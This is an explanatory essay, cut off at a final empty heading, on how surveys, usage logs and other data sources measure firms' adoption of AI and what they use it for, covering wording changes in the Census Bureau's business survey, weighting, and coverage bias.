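# Measuring What Firms Use AI Systems to Do and Optimize For

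## What it means to measure firms' use of AI

Firms use artificial intelligence to draft letters, write software, answer customers, forecast demand, detect fraud and decide who gets a loan. Since the late 2010s, statistical offices, central banks, academic economists and, more recently, AI companies have tried to find out how common this use is and what it consists of. They draw on questionnaires to managers and workers, AI providers' records of customer activity, payment data, government contracts, public registers, company reports and job advertisements.

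Recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, as Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI*. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three survey results for the United States at the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three can be right because the first counts firms, the second counts people who use AI, and the third counts everyone who works at a firm that has adopted it. The wording of survey questions also matters. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the US Census Bureau's rate rose from 10% to 17% in November 2025 when the Bureau broadened its question.

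Adoption rates, however they are defined, give almost no information about what firms do with AI, and learning that requires looking inside the firm.

### One firm, three applications

A hypothetical consumer lender has 600 employees, 400 of whom use a writing assistant the firm bought for emails and reports. Its data team has built a credit-scoring model that rates each of the 200,000 loan applications it receives a year. Twelve developers use a coding agent, a program that takes a task description, reads and changes the firm's code, and runs the tests on its own.

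The lender would answer yes to a survey asking whether it uses AI, and so would a dental practice whose receptionist drafts reminders with a chatbot. The lender would still answer yes if it scrapped the scoring model, its only system that makes decisions about customers.

How the lender's AI use divides up depends on what one counts:

- **Workers.** The writing assistant is nearly everything, with 400 users against the developers' twelve.
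- **Messages.** The writing assistant probably leads again. The scoring model is absent, because nobody writes messages to it.
- **Tokens.** These are the small units of text that a language model reads and generates. The coding agent may well come out on top, since it goes on producing text long after the developer has stopped typing.
- **Dollars.** The assistant and the agent appear as suppliers' invoices. The scoring model appears mostly as salaries, which no one books as AI.
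- **Applications.** Each of the three counts once.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, defines an application as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within one organization. Castellacci argues that economists should count applications because the interesting properties of AI use belong to applications, not firms. For example, one can ask whether a particular system was built or bought, but the question makes little sense for a firm that has done both, such as Castellacci's example of a firm with commercial marketing tools and an in-house credit-scoring model. A firm-level figure is therefore an average over a set of applications that the researcher never observes.

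Castellacci cites a French survey in which nearly 15% of the firms using AI both bought and developed it. Those data are from 2018, before chatbots, so they are a poor guide to today's rate. Castellacci treats hidden differences in composition as only one of several possible reasons that published estimates vary, along with definitions, sampling, survey year and the choice of respondent.

Applications can be hard to count. If the legal department uses the lender's writing assistant to summarize contracts and the marketing department uses it to write advertisements, the assistant counts as two applications under the definition above but appears as one line in the IT department's list of licenses. A system that one company builds and another buys also counts as two applications, one for each company.

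### Adoption, intensity and composition

Researchers measure three things about AI use, and the choice of unit affects all of them. The adoption rate is the share of firms (or workers) that use AI at all. Intensity is how much those adopters use it. Composition is how their use is split among tasks, business functions, technologies or objectives.

The measured adoption rate depends heavily on weighting. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workers. If 99 firms have ten workers each, one firm has 1,000, and only the largest uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 1% and the employment-weighted rate is about 50%. The actual US distribution is similarly lopsided. According to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms and hold 56% of employment. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in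 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, calculated both rates from the same Census survey answers and got 18% by firm and 32% by employment.

Bonney and colleagues distinguish between AI use by the firm, deployment in particular business functions, and use by workers in their tasks. They find that workers may use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and that a firm may adopt AI without its workers using it.

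Intensity has no standard measure. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the workplace version of ChatGPT with OpenAI's own records and used four measures: messages per employee in the weeks when a firm is active, weekly active users per employee, output tokens per employee, and messages per active user. The paper states that no single measure is sufficient. For example, a firm where everybody sends two messages a week can have the same message total as a firm where five analysts send hundreds. In the paper's sample of US public companies, larger firms were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee once they had, so whether larger firms appear to use it more depends on whether one measures adoption or intensity.

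The measured mix of tasks depends even more on how use is counted. Chatterji and colleagues computed both the share of weekly users who do a given task at least once and the share of all messages that the task accounts for. Legal and regulatory work, financial and tax work, and market research reach many users but account for comparatively few messages, while technical writing and message drafting rank high on both measures. Industries look quite different from one another by share of users and rather similar by share of messages, so the same dataset could support either answer to whether finance firms use AI for distinctive purposes.

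The results also depend on weighting. Pooling all users gives the largest customers the most influence, whereas averaging each firm's shares describes the typical customer. Chatterji and colleagues calculate the mix of users' job titles both ways. But they point out that the share of users who are engineers does not show what share of engineers are users, because OpenAI does not know how many engineers its customers employ.

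The largest gap between units of measurement comes from coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, among customers on business and enterprise plans. Only 17.3% of active users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens. Business use of OpenAI's products is therefore mainly chat if one counts users and mainly agents if one counts tokens. Neither count measures economic value, since an agent can write thousands of tokens for a trivial fix and a lawyer can settle a contract with one question.

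Dollars would be a natural common unit for measuring firms' use of AI. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau plans to include a question on spending on AI technologies in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. But the Bureau publishes the survey's results after a long delay, and in mid-2026 the newest available data were for 2023.

### Kinds of AI and levels of objective

Generative AI, such as the writing assistant and the coding agent, produces text, code, images or other content. Predictive AI, such as the credit model, scores, classifies or forecasts, usually from structured records like repayment histories or sales figures. Castellacci calls predictive AI "analytical" and adds a third class, perceptual AI, for systems that interpret images, sound and sensor data. Most of those systems also classify, so a two-way split groups them with predictive AI. An agent is a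 model deployed with some autonomy over a series of steps, which Castellacci does not count as a separate technology.

The distinction matters in practice because much of the new evidence since 2022 covers only generative AI. In the executive survey that Allen cites, 78% of the labor force worked at firms using some AI and 54% at firms using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so roughly a quarter worked at firms that reported using AI but no language model. That gap is too large to ignore, even though this is one survey from one month and executives may not know everything their staff do.

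The word "objective" also needs splitting, since people use it for things at three different levels:

- The **business purpose** is what the firm says an application is for, such as lower cost, more sales or new products. For the credit model it might be smaller losses on loans.
- The **operating metric** is the number by which the firm judges the application. The lender might watch the share of approved borrowers who default within a year, or the minutes between request and decision.
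- The **system objective** is what the software itself is trained, programmed or instructed to maximize or achieve. A credit model is typically trained to minimize its prediction error on past loans.

A firm's purpose in using a system, the measure it judges the system by, and the system's objective can differ. The lender may have bought the writing assistant to save staff time and then judge it by the number of weekly users, because the vendor's dashboard displays that number. Most of the assistant's system objective comes from the vendor's training, in which the lender had no say. Evidence about a purpose is therefore weak evidence about what a system optimizes, and Castellacci found that only four of 44 recent firm-level studies record purposes at all.

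### Coverage

Every source picks up some uses more readily than others. Let s_k be the true share of use k in all AI use, and let c_k be its coverage, meaning the probability that a use of kind k appears in the source. The share that one observes in the source, o_k, is then

o_k = s_k c_k / Σ_j s_j c_j

where the sum runs over all kinds of use j. The numerator is the amount of use k that reaches the data, and the denominator is the amount of use of every kind that reaches it.

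Suppose that 40% of AI use in an economy is customer chat, 30% is scoring people for credit, jobs or insurance, and 30% is coding. An economist obtains the usage log of a company that sells access to a language model. The log contains half of all customer chat and 80% of coding. It contains no scoring, because firms in this example score people with statistical models on their own computers.

| Use | True share (s) | Coverage (c) | s × c | Share in the log |
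|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Scoring people | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Coding | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.44 | 100% |

Coding now has a larger share than customer chat, and scoring no longer appears in the log. A reader can't detect the omission from the log because the remaining shares still add up to 100%.

Uneven coverage makes the log's shares wrong, and a log twice as large with the same unevenness would be just as wrong. A log that contained just 5% of each kind of use would reproduce the true shares, because a constant coverage rate c cancels out of the formula. Zero coverage is worse than low coverage, because reweighting cannot recover a use the log never recorded. An economy with 57% customer chat, 43% coding and no scoring would have produced exactly the same log.

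Suppose there is also a public register whose rules require entries mainly for systems that affect people's rights, with coverage of 0.1 for customer chat, 0.9 for scoring and 0 for coding. Its entries would be 87% scoring and 13% chat. An analyst using the log and an analyst using the register would reach very different conclusions about how firms use AI, even if both calculated correctly.

The task figures of Chatterji and colleagues cover only AI use that meets several conditions. The firm must have a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, and the worker must use it. The data therefore exclude personal accounts, other subscription plans, other vendors' products, and the API, through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model. The firm must also have usable job-title and industry information and classified messages from its 26th week as a customer, which leaves 973 organizations. Some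 firms are more likely to meet these conditions than others. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424.

The formula assumes that each recorded use is labeled correctly, but Chatterji and colleagues rely on an automated classifier and end up with a substantial "other" category. It also requires both shares to be in the same unit, so it cannot relate a true share of applications to an observed share of tokens, however good the coverage is. The coverages above are invented, and researchers seldom know the real ones. Some gaps are hard even to notice. Goldschlag points out that workers may not realize that the specialized software they use contains AI, and so leave it out when they answer a survey.

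### Different data, different objects

Data sources on AI in firms differ in what they record, as well as in coverage, which is how completely they record it. Babina (2026) makes this difference in what is recorded the main argument of *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the firm-level data. She distinguishes datasets that capture invention from those that capture use, internal capability building from outsourcing, and realized activity from investors' perceptions of it. Studies of "AI in firms" can reach different conclusions simply because their data record different things, and Babina offers a framework for choosing a measure to suit the question.

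In Castellacci's review, studies based on patents include only firms that develop AI, because a firm that only buys it has nothing to patent, while studies of a single vendor's product include only buyers. Job advertisements overrepresent firms that build AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, found that almost 6% of firms had a posting that mentioned AI at the end of 2025, a third of the Census Bureau's adoption rate at the time. Both figures can be right, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring anyone for it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scores the annual reports of 510 large US companies from 1 to 5 for AI adoption. Managers write those reports for investors, so the scores reflect both what a company does and what its managers want investors to hear.

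A patent database would contain nothing about the invented lender. Its job advertisements would show that it has a data team, which would suggest that it might have a scoring model. The vendors' logs would record its use of the writing assistant and the coding agent, and its annual report would describe whatever management chose to include. Anyone studying how AI affects borrowers would need a source that covers the scoring model, which even the most detailed log of chatbot messages would not.

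| Source | What it counts | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm surveys | Firms, with or without employment weights | A manager's answer on whether the firm uses AI and, in some surveys, in which functions |
| Worker surveys | Workers | People's own accounts of using AI at work |
| Usage logs | Users, messages, tokens | What customers did with one provider's product |
| Payment and procurement records | Dollars, contracts | Purchases from AI suppliers |
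| Public registers | Applications | Systems that organizations, mostly public bodies, must declare |
| Vendor case studies | Applications | Deployments that a seller chose to publicize |
| Company filings | Firms | What management tells investors about AI |
| Job postings and employee records | Vacancies, employees | Firms' demand for AI skills and the staff who have them |

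## How surveys count the firms that use AI

Surveys measure what firms use AI for only among firms that report using it, so if a firm uses AI but isn't counted as a user, its uses are missed too. The US Census Bureau has reworded its question twice within a year, and European statisticians ask theirs quite differently. Comparing the results shows how much a measured adoption rate depends on the wording, the weighting and who answers.

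### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The figure of 18% of American firms using AI at the end of 2025 comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000, and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks. Each business therefore gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, after which the Bureau draws a new sample. The survey covers nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), so it leaves out self-employed people with no staff.

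The form takes about nine minutes to complete and deals mostly with inventories, demand and prices. One question is whether the business used AI in a given two-week period, and the possible answers are yes, no and do not know. Another is whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. Because the first question covers only two weeks, a firm that uses AI only at tax time will usually answer no.

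Most surveyed firms do not reply. Allen puts the average at about 20,000 replies per wave in the last four waves of 2025, roughly 10% of a panel. Treating these replies as a simple random sample gives a sampling error of only about half a percentage point either way. But we can't tell from them whether the roughly 180,000 firms that didn't reply use AI at a similar rate.

Allen found that 10–11% of respondents ticked "do not know" in the same four waves. If the 18% is a share of all replies, leaving out these respondents raises the rate to about 20%, and counting them all as users raises it to nearly 29%. The 29% figure is an extreme case, but it shows that the "do not know" answers matter far more than sampling error.

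Results for large firms are much noisier than the national rate. By Allen's count, firms with 250 or more employees sent in 2.2% of the replies, or about 440 per wave. At an adoption rate of 13%, the margin of error is about three points for one wave and more than one point for an average of six. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use at large companies slipping from around 14% in July to 12% in August, which was thin evidence that large firms were giving up on AI. A year later the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found the share at about 40% in the same source. The question had changed in between, so the two levels are not comparable, but under the new question alone the share rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

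### From "goods or services" to "any business function"

From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It intended this wording to capture significant use and exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November 2025, it began asking instead about use "in any of its business functions". This change raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17%.

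Growth in AI use can explain very little of that jump. The old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. A federal government shutdown interrupted the survey just before the change, but at that rate even a three-month gap would account for only about one of the seven points.

The size of the jump varied by industry. Allen reports a rise of 10.6 points (47%) in professional, scientific and technical services, which implies an increase from about 23% to 33%. In manufacturing, the rise was 7.5 points (159%), which implies an increase from about 5% to 12%. The old question therefore identified about two-thirds as many AI users as the new one in professional services, but only about two-fifths as many in manufacturing.

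The old wording missed a larger share of AI use in manufacturing than in professional firms, probably because manufacturers more often use AI for work other than production. A consultant who uses AI to write a client's report is using it to produce a service, but a furniture maker who uses it to write advertisements is not using it to produce furniture. Manufacturers appeared about a fifth as likely as professional firms to use AI under the old wording, and more than a third as likely under the new wording. Anyone who used the earlier figures to see where AI was spreading would have underestimated manufacturing.

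The change also meant starting the series again. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones, since the right multiplier is about 1.5 in one industry and 2.6 in another. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and publishes its own adoption index, supports the new wording in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, but reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because of the restart. Ramp argues that a survey of AI at work should cover the back office, where a great deal of American work happens. Critics might object that the broader wording counts weaker uses that have nothing to do with production. If the aim is to learn what firms use AI for, Ramp's argument is convincing, because a question limited to production cannot reveal other uses.

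### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

Under the 2025 wording, the AI use rate for all US businesses rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. This 7.3-point rise over eleven months was about as large as the immediate increase from the change in wording.

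In September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". To comply, the Bureau changed its wording again. Since 19 October it has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that the term was formerly artificial intelligence.

The Bureau replaced its examples at the same time. The old question listed technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new one, which Willison reproduces, lists things firms do with them, including data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service, forecasting, pricing and quality control. An unfamiliar name may confuse people who would have said yes, while a list of ordinary business tasks may remind others that they use AI. The two edits could therefore push the results in opposite directions, so an unchanged rate would not prove that the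 new name had no effect.

The first results suggest some confusion. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share of unsure businesses at 13.9% after the rename and notes that nobody has established a link between the rename and the rise. The share was 10–11% in late 2025. Some of the rise may have come before October, so the rename may not explain all of it. Still, if everyone who moved to "do not know" would otherwise have answered yes, the three-point shift would cancel four or five months of growth in reported AI use at the 2026 pace.

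The rotating panels should provide better evidence. Each business last saw the question 12 weeks earlier, under the old name, so the Bureau can compare the same firm's answers before and after the change. All six panels will have completed the new form once by about January 2027. Giving each wording to a random half of one panel would be a cleaner test, because neither growth nor the mix of respondents could then explain a difference.

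### What firms expect and what they do

Researchers can use the question about the next six months to check how well firms understand their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares the share of firms that expected to be using AI with the share that reported using it six months later. The expected share was too high at first, then briefly too low, and more recently close to the reported share.

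TechInformed, a trade publication, reports some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated growth.

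BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that firms' predictions were within two percentage points of actual use on average, with wide variation between industries. An error of two points matters more when a twentieth of firms use AI, as in the survey's early days, than when a fifth do. Highfill and Samuels' explanation is that firms have learned to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want a longer series before they call it a trend. Some predictions can't be compared with actual use because the question changed in November 2025, so firms that gave their expectations in the summer of 2025 answered the old question and reported their actual use under the new one.

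Agreement between the totals also doesn't show that individual firms predict well. If 3% of firms planned to start using AI and didn't, and another 3% started without having planned to, the two national rates would match exactly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where the national rate is heading than of any firm's planning. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. The 24.6% measured in the autumn was slightly above that range.

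### Counting firms and counting workers

Besides its firm-weighted and employment-weighted adoption rates, an economy has a third rate, the share of workers who use AI themselves. Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 10 workers each, of which 15% use AI, and five firms with 400 workers each, of which 60% use it. The firm-weighted rate is

(95 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.60) / 100 = 17%

and the employment-weighted rate is

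(950 × 0.15 + 2,000 × 0.60) / 2,950 = 46%

If half the staff at each firm that uses AI work with it themselves, then 23% of workers use AI.

Real figures follow the same pattern. The table below combines Allen's size distributions with the adoption rates in Willison's chart, which are averages over six waves up to 4 October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of the rates for the chart's four smallest size classes.

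| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The share of firms using AI is 23% when each firm counts equally and 34% when firms are weighted by employment. The second figure is probably a little low, because it treats all firms with 250 or more workers alike. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found rates of 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. AI use does not always rise with firm size, since firms with one to four employees are slightly more likely to use AI (23.3%) than firms with five to nine (21.1%).

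People can easily leave out the weighting when they repeat a figure. Allen describes the 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives, as an employment-weighted rate. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, write that 78% of US firms use AI, although several of them worked on the survey. In the invented economy above, the same mistake would mean reporting that 46% of firms use AI when only 17% do.

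These are the main American estimates from around the end of 2025:

| Who answers | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census respondents | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | Allen |
| Census respondents | The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Census respondents | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
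| Census respondents | The same, weighted by employment | 41% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Executives | Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 78% | Allen |
| Executives | Firms that use large language models, weighted by employment | 54% | Allen |
| Workers | People who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% | Allen |

### Eurostat's list and the projection of 34%

Surveys of workers find that Americans use AI on the job more than Europeans do, while surveys of firms have found higher adoption in Europe. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to the questionnaires. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms with ten or more employees in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation, and asks whether the firm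 uses any of them for any business purpose.

Firms in that survey also report what they use AI for, so each country has two adoption rates, one for any purpose and one for production processes. Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production processes. The rate for any purpose is on average about five times the production rate, and countries that rank high on one tend to rank high on the other.

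The St. Louis Fed's economists used this relationship to estimate what share of US firms would have reported using AI if asked a European-style question. In early 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. In a European country with that production rate, about 34% of firms would be expected to use AI for any purpose. That is roughly the Netherlands' rate, and it would have put the United States level with the leading European countries.

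The Bureau then broadened its question and got 17%. The shortfall from the projection is larger than it looks, because the production rate had reached 10% by October 2025, and the same method projects 45.4% from that rate.

Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, but dropping them from the American data does not change the gap much. The St. Louis Fed thinks Eurostat's list of eight technologies matters more, because a manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember transcription software that a general question about AI would not bring to mind. It points out that the Census Bureau's two AI supplements, which asked about more technologies and functions, found higher rates of AI use.

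The latest supplement suggests that such prompts help, but not enough. It found AI use in a business function at 18% of firms and workers using AI in their tasks at 23%. Some firms have one without the other, so the share with either is somewhat above 23%. That share could reach 34% only if just 7% of firms had both, which is hard to believe because about three in five of the firms using AI in a business function would then have no worker using it for tasks.

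The European multiplier may be too large for the American question. European managers choose "production processes" from a list that also includes marketing, accounting and business organization, so a law firm that uses AI to organize its cases can report that use under another category. The American question had no such list, and because law firms sell services, they could reasonably count almost any use as production. The small jump in professional services and the large one in manufacturing fit this reading. The Bureau's own evidence puts the ratio of any-purpose use to production use at about 1.7, while the European ratio of five reflects differences in both use and questionnaires.

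The St. Louis Fed concludes that the gap between worker and firm adoption was mostly illusory. The evidence supports a weaker claim. The old survey wording missed a good deal of AI use, and weighting hides more, but the 34% projection looks more like an upper bound than an estimate.

### Executives and the people who fill in the forms

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the Census survey's 18% adoption rate and the executive survey's 78%. Allen suggests that different sample distributions, together with higher adoption at large firms, probably explain a considerable share of the gap. But the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted rate for the same period is 32%, so weighting accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points. The other 46 points remain when both surveys are weighted by employment.

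*Firm Data on AI* describes the wider project to which the American survey belongs. Its researchers worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey found that 69% of firms used AI on average. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. The most common uses they reported were text generation with large language models, visual content creation and data processing with machine learning.

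The threshold for "use" is probably part of the explanation. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. A chief executive who uses a chatbot for an hour a week will probably report that the firm uses AI, but the person who fills in the Census form might not count that as use in a business function. Allen adds that people who have seen the Bureau's older, more conservative question several times may still take it to mean substantial use.

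Answers also depend on what the respondent knows. The Bureau does not always reach someone who knows what software the company uses. A chief executive has a wide view, but may not know what happens on individual desks. Allen cites Census research showing that most BTOS respondents who lack the knowledge tick "do not know". Only 10–11% of respondents do so, which can explain only a small part of a 46-point gap. That share does not include respondents who wrongly believe that the answer is no.

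Executives may also want to look modern. Allen notes that the pressure has probably reversed since 2023, when firms worried about security, and staff had reason to keep quiet about using chatbots. Boards and investors now expect to hear about AI. Allen cites a gap in expectations as possibly relevant evidence. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expect it to add 0.5%.

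That gap is weak evidence of exaggeration, since the two groups may have different expectations about the future. More than 90% of the same executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. If they were inflating their answers to impress someone, they would probably have claimed some results. Their answers suggest that many firms use AI lightly, and would count as users under a low threshold but not a high one.

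The worker figure of 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey has run since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024. Unsanctioned use by staff, often called shadow AI, affects the comparison between firms and workers. Early workplace surveys found that much AI use happened without managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between the firm and worker figures, given how many executives now report adoption.

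That argument holds for the executive survey. If 78% of the labor force works at firms that use AI, 41% of workers could easily use it with their employers' knowledge. The argument does not hold for the Census survey. In that survey, firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment, so 41% of all workers could use generative AI with their employers' knowledge only if every worker at those firms used it and no one elsewhere did.

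The worker survey has no two-week limit, so its weekly figure makes a fairer comparison. In November 2025, 35.2% of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week. For the Bureau's survey to match that figure, about 86% of the staff at firms that report using AI would have to be weekly users, if no one at any other firm was. But Bick and colleagues find that fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most occupations and tasks. Some of the difference may come from workers the Bureau's survey does not cover, such as government employees, or from the worker survey's online sample being more comfortable with AI than most people. The rest is probably use that the person answering for the firm did not know about or did not count, and the Bureau's data on what firms do with AI would leave it out as well.

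## What firms and workers tell surveys they use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS that asked firms in detail what they do with AI. The longer form took about 20 minutes, and roughly 117,000 businesses replied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyzes the answers at the level of the firm, its business functions and its workers' tasks.

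The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) begins with the usual two-week question. Respondents then mark yes, no or don't know for AI use over the last six months in each of 15 functions, from production of goods to legal and compliance. Later, they report whether employees used generative AI for work and, if so, select the tasks from a list of nine.

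Among firms that used AI in at least one function, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% selected writing or editing as a use, 50% searching for information or technical help, and 47% document analysis. Only 13% selected coding, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

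Strategy may rank high partly because of who answers the survey. In a small firm, that is often the owner, who is also the person most likely to ask a chatbot about the business plan.

About 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer functions, and 65% of firms with generative AI in workers' tasks used it for three or fewer tasks. These low counts partly reflect firm size, because the figures count every firm equally and a roofing company with four workers may have no legal or research work to use AI for. Question format probably matters too. A grid makes respondents consider every function, but respondents ticking tasks on a list can stop after the obvious ones, so firms may use generative AI for more tasks than they reported.

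### Firms without users, and users without firms

Since 23% of firms reported worker use of AI and 18% reported firm use, at least 5% reported worker use without firm use. Different time windows may explain some of these cases, because the firm figure covers two weeks and the worker question covers six months.

Worker use can occur without firm use when staff open a chatbot on their own initiative and the manager doesn't regard that as the business using AI. The questionnaire allows for this because respondents who answer no for the functions are still asked about employees. A firm can also use AI when none of its workers do, if a system runs without anyone operating it. If the invented lender canceled its writing assistant and coding agent, its credit model would still score applicants, but no employee would be using AI for a task.

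The line between a worker's task and a business function is blurry, however. An employee who writes advertisements with a chatbot is doing marketing, whether or not anyone approved it, so a firm that reports the task but not the function may only be interpreting "this business" narrowly. TechInformed also points out that the firm's respondent, not its workers, answers the questions about worker use, so the 23% includes only the use that managers know about.

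### Effects on tasks and jobs

The paper reports that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, meaning to help employees with work they still do. That percentage covers only firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. Tabarrok's figures for all AI-using firms are much lower: 44% said AI had supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10% said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a new task.

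The two sets of figures together imply that about 48% of AI-using firms reported some effect on tasks, since the 44% that reported augmentation are 91% of the firms with any effect (44 / 0.91). About 32% of AI-using firms reported only augmentation (0.66 × 48), and roughly half reported no effect on tasks.

That half is hard to interpret. A firm that uses AI for marketing must be using it to do something staff used to do, to help staff, or to do something new. The main exception is AI that replaces older software or equipment, which 16% of AI-using firms reported in a separate question. Many respondents probably thought the task question was about noticeable changes and left out small ones, such as writing emails faster.

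Few firms replace tasks with AI, and most of those replace only a small number. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census Bureau presentation (Jarmin 2026), puts the share that replace tasks at about one in four. This can't be a share of all firms, since fewer than one in five uses AI in a business function, but it is close to the 21% that Tabarrok's figures imply for firms reporting some effect on tasks (10 / 48). Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced a small number, 22% a moderate number and 7% a large number. In the Bureau's first AI supplement two years earlier, 13% replaced a moderate number and 2.4% a large number. But the form does not define these amounts, so "a large number" might mean five tasks at a dental practice and 500 at a bank.

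In the survey, 2% of AI-using firms, or about 0.4% of all firms, reported that AI reduced their employment. The paper gives this as 2% of firms, but firms without AI in any function skip the question. In Tabarrok's tabulation, 2.0% of these AI-using firms reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change. Weighting by employment gives essentially the same result.

These answers record the direction of a change in employment but not its size, so a firm that cut one job counts the same as a firm that cut a thousand. A manager who left a vacancy unfilled might well answer that employment did not change. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes the Bureau's plan to cover hiring by adding a question about AI's effect on new employees to the regular form, along with the existing questions on generative AI and total employment. The plan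 does not move the grid of functions to the regular form, so data on where firms use AI will appear less often than data on how AI affects their staffing.

### What the regressions can show

The paper also relates firms' performance and employment to how widely they use AI, considering the number of functions, workers' tasks, and operational investment such as training staff, buying technology and redesigning workflows. Most adopters have invested little. Tabarrok reports that 64% changed nothing to use AI, 15% trained existing staff, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills.

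Firms that use AI more widely on these measures perform better commercially. Firms with AI in more functions, or with more operational investment, are more likely to report that AI reduced employment. Workers' use of AI in tasks has no significant link with job cuts once the regression controls for the other two measures.

The paper does not interpret these results as causal, with good reason. Successful firms may have more money to experiment with AI. Respondents also rate their own firm's performance, from poor to excellent, on the same survey that asks about AI use, so an optimistic manager could overstate both. A firm that uses AI in ten functions has ten places where it might cut jobs, so firms that use AI more broadly would be more likely to report job cuts even if AI had the same small effect in every function.

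The result for workers' tasks is the most fragile. If employees' experiments with chatbots lead management to extend AI to more functions, a regression that holds the number of functions constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. The number of reported employment cuts is also small. If about 18% of the 117,000 respondents used AI, some 21,000 firms answered the employment question and only about 420 reported a decrease. The regressions do show that the reported cuts are concentrated in firms that have spread AI across the business and spent money on it.

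### European answers to a different list

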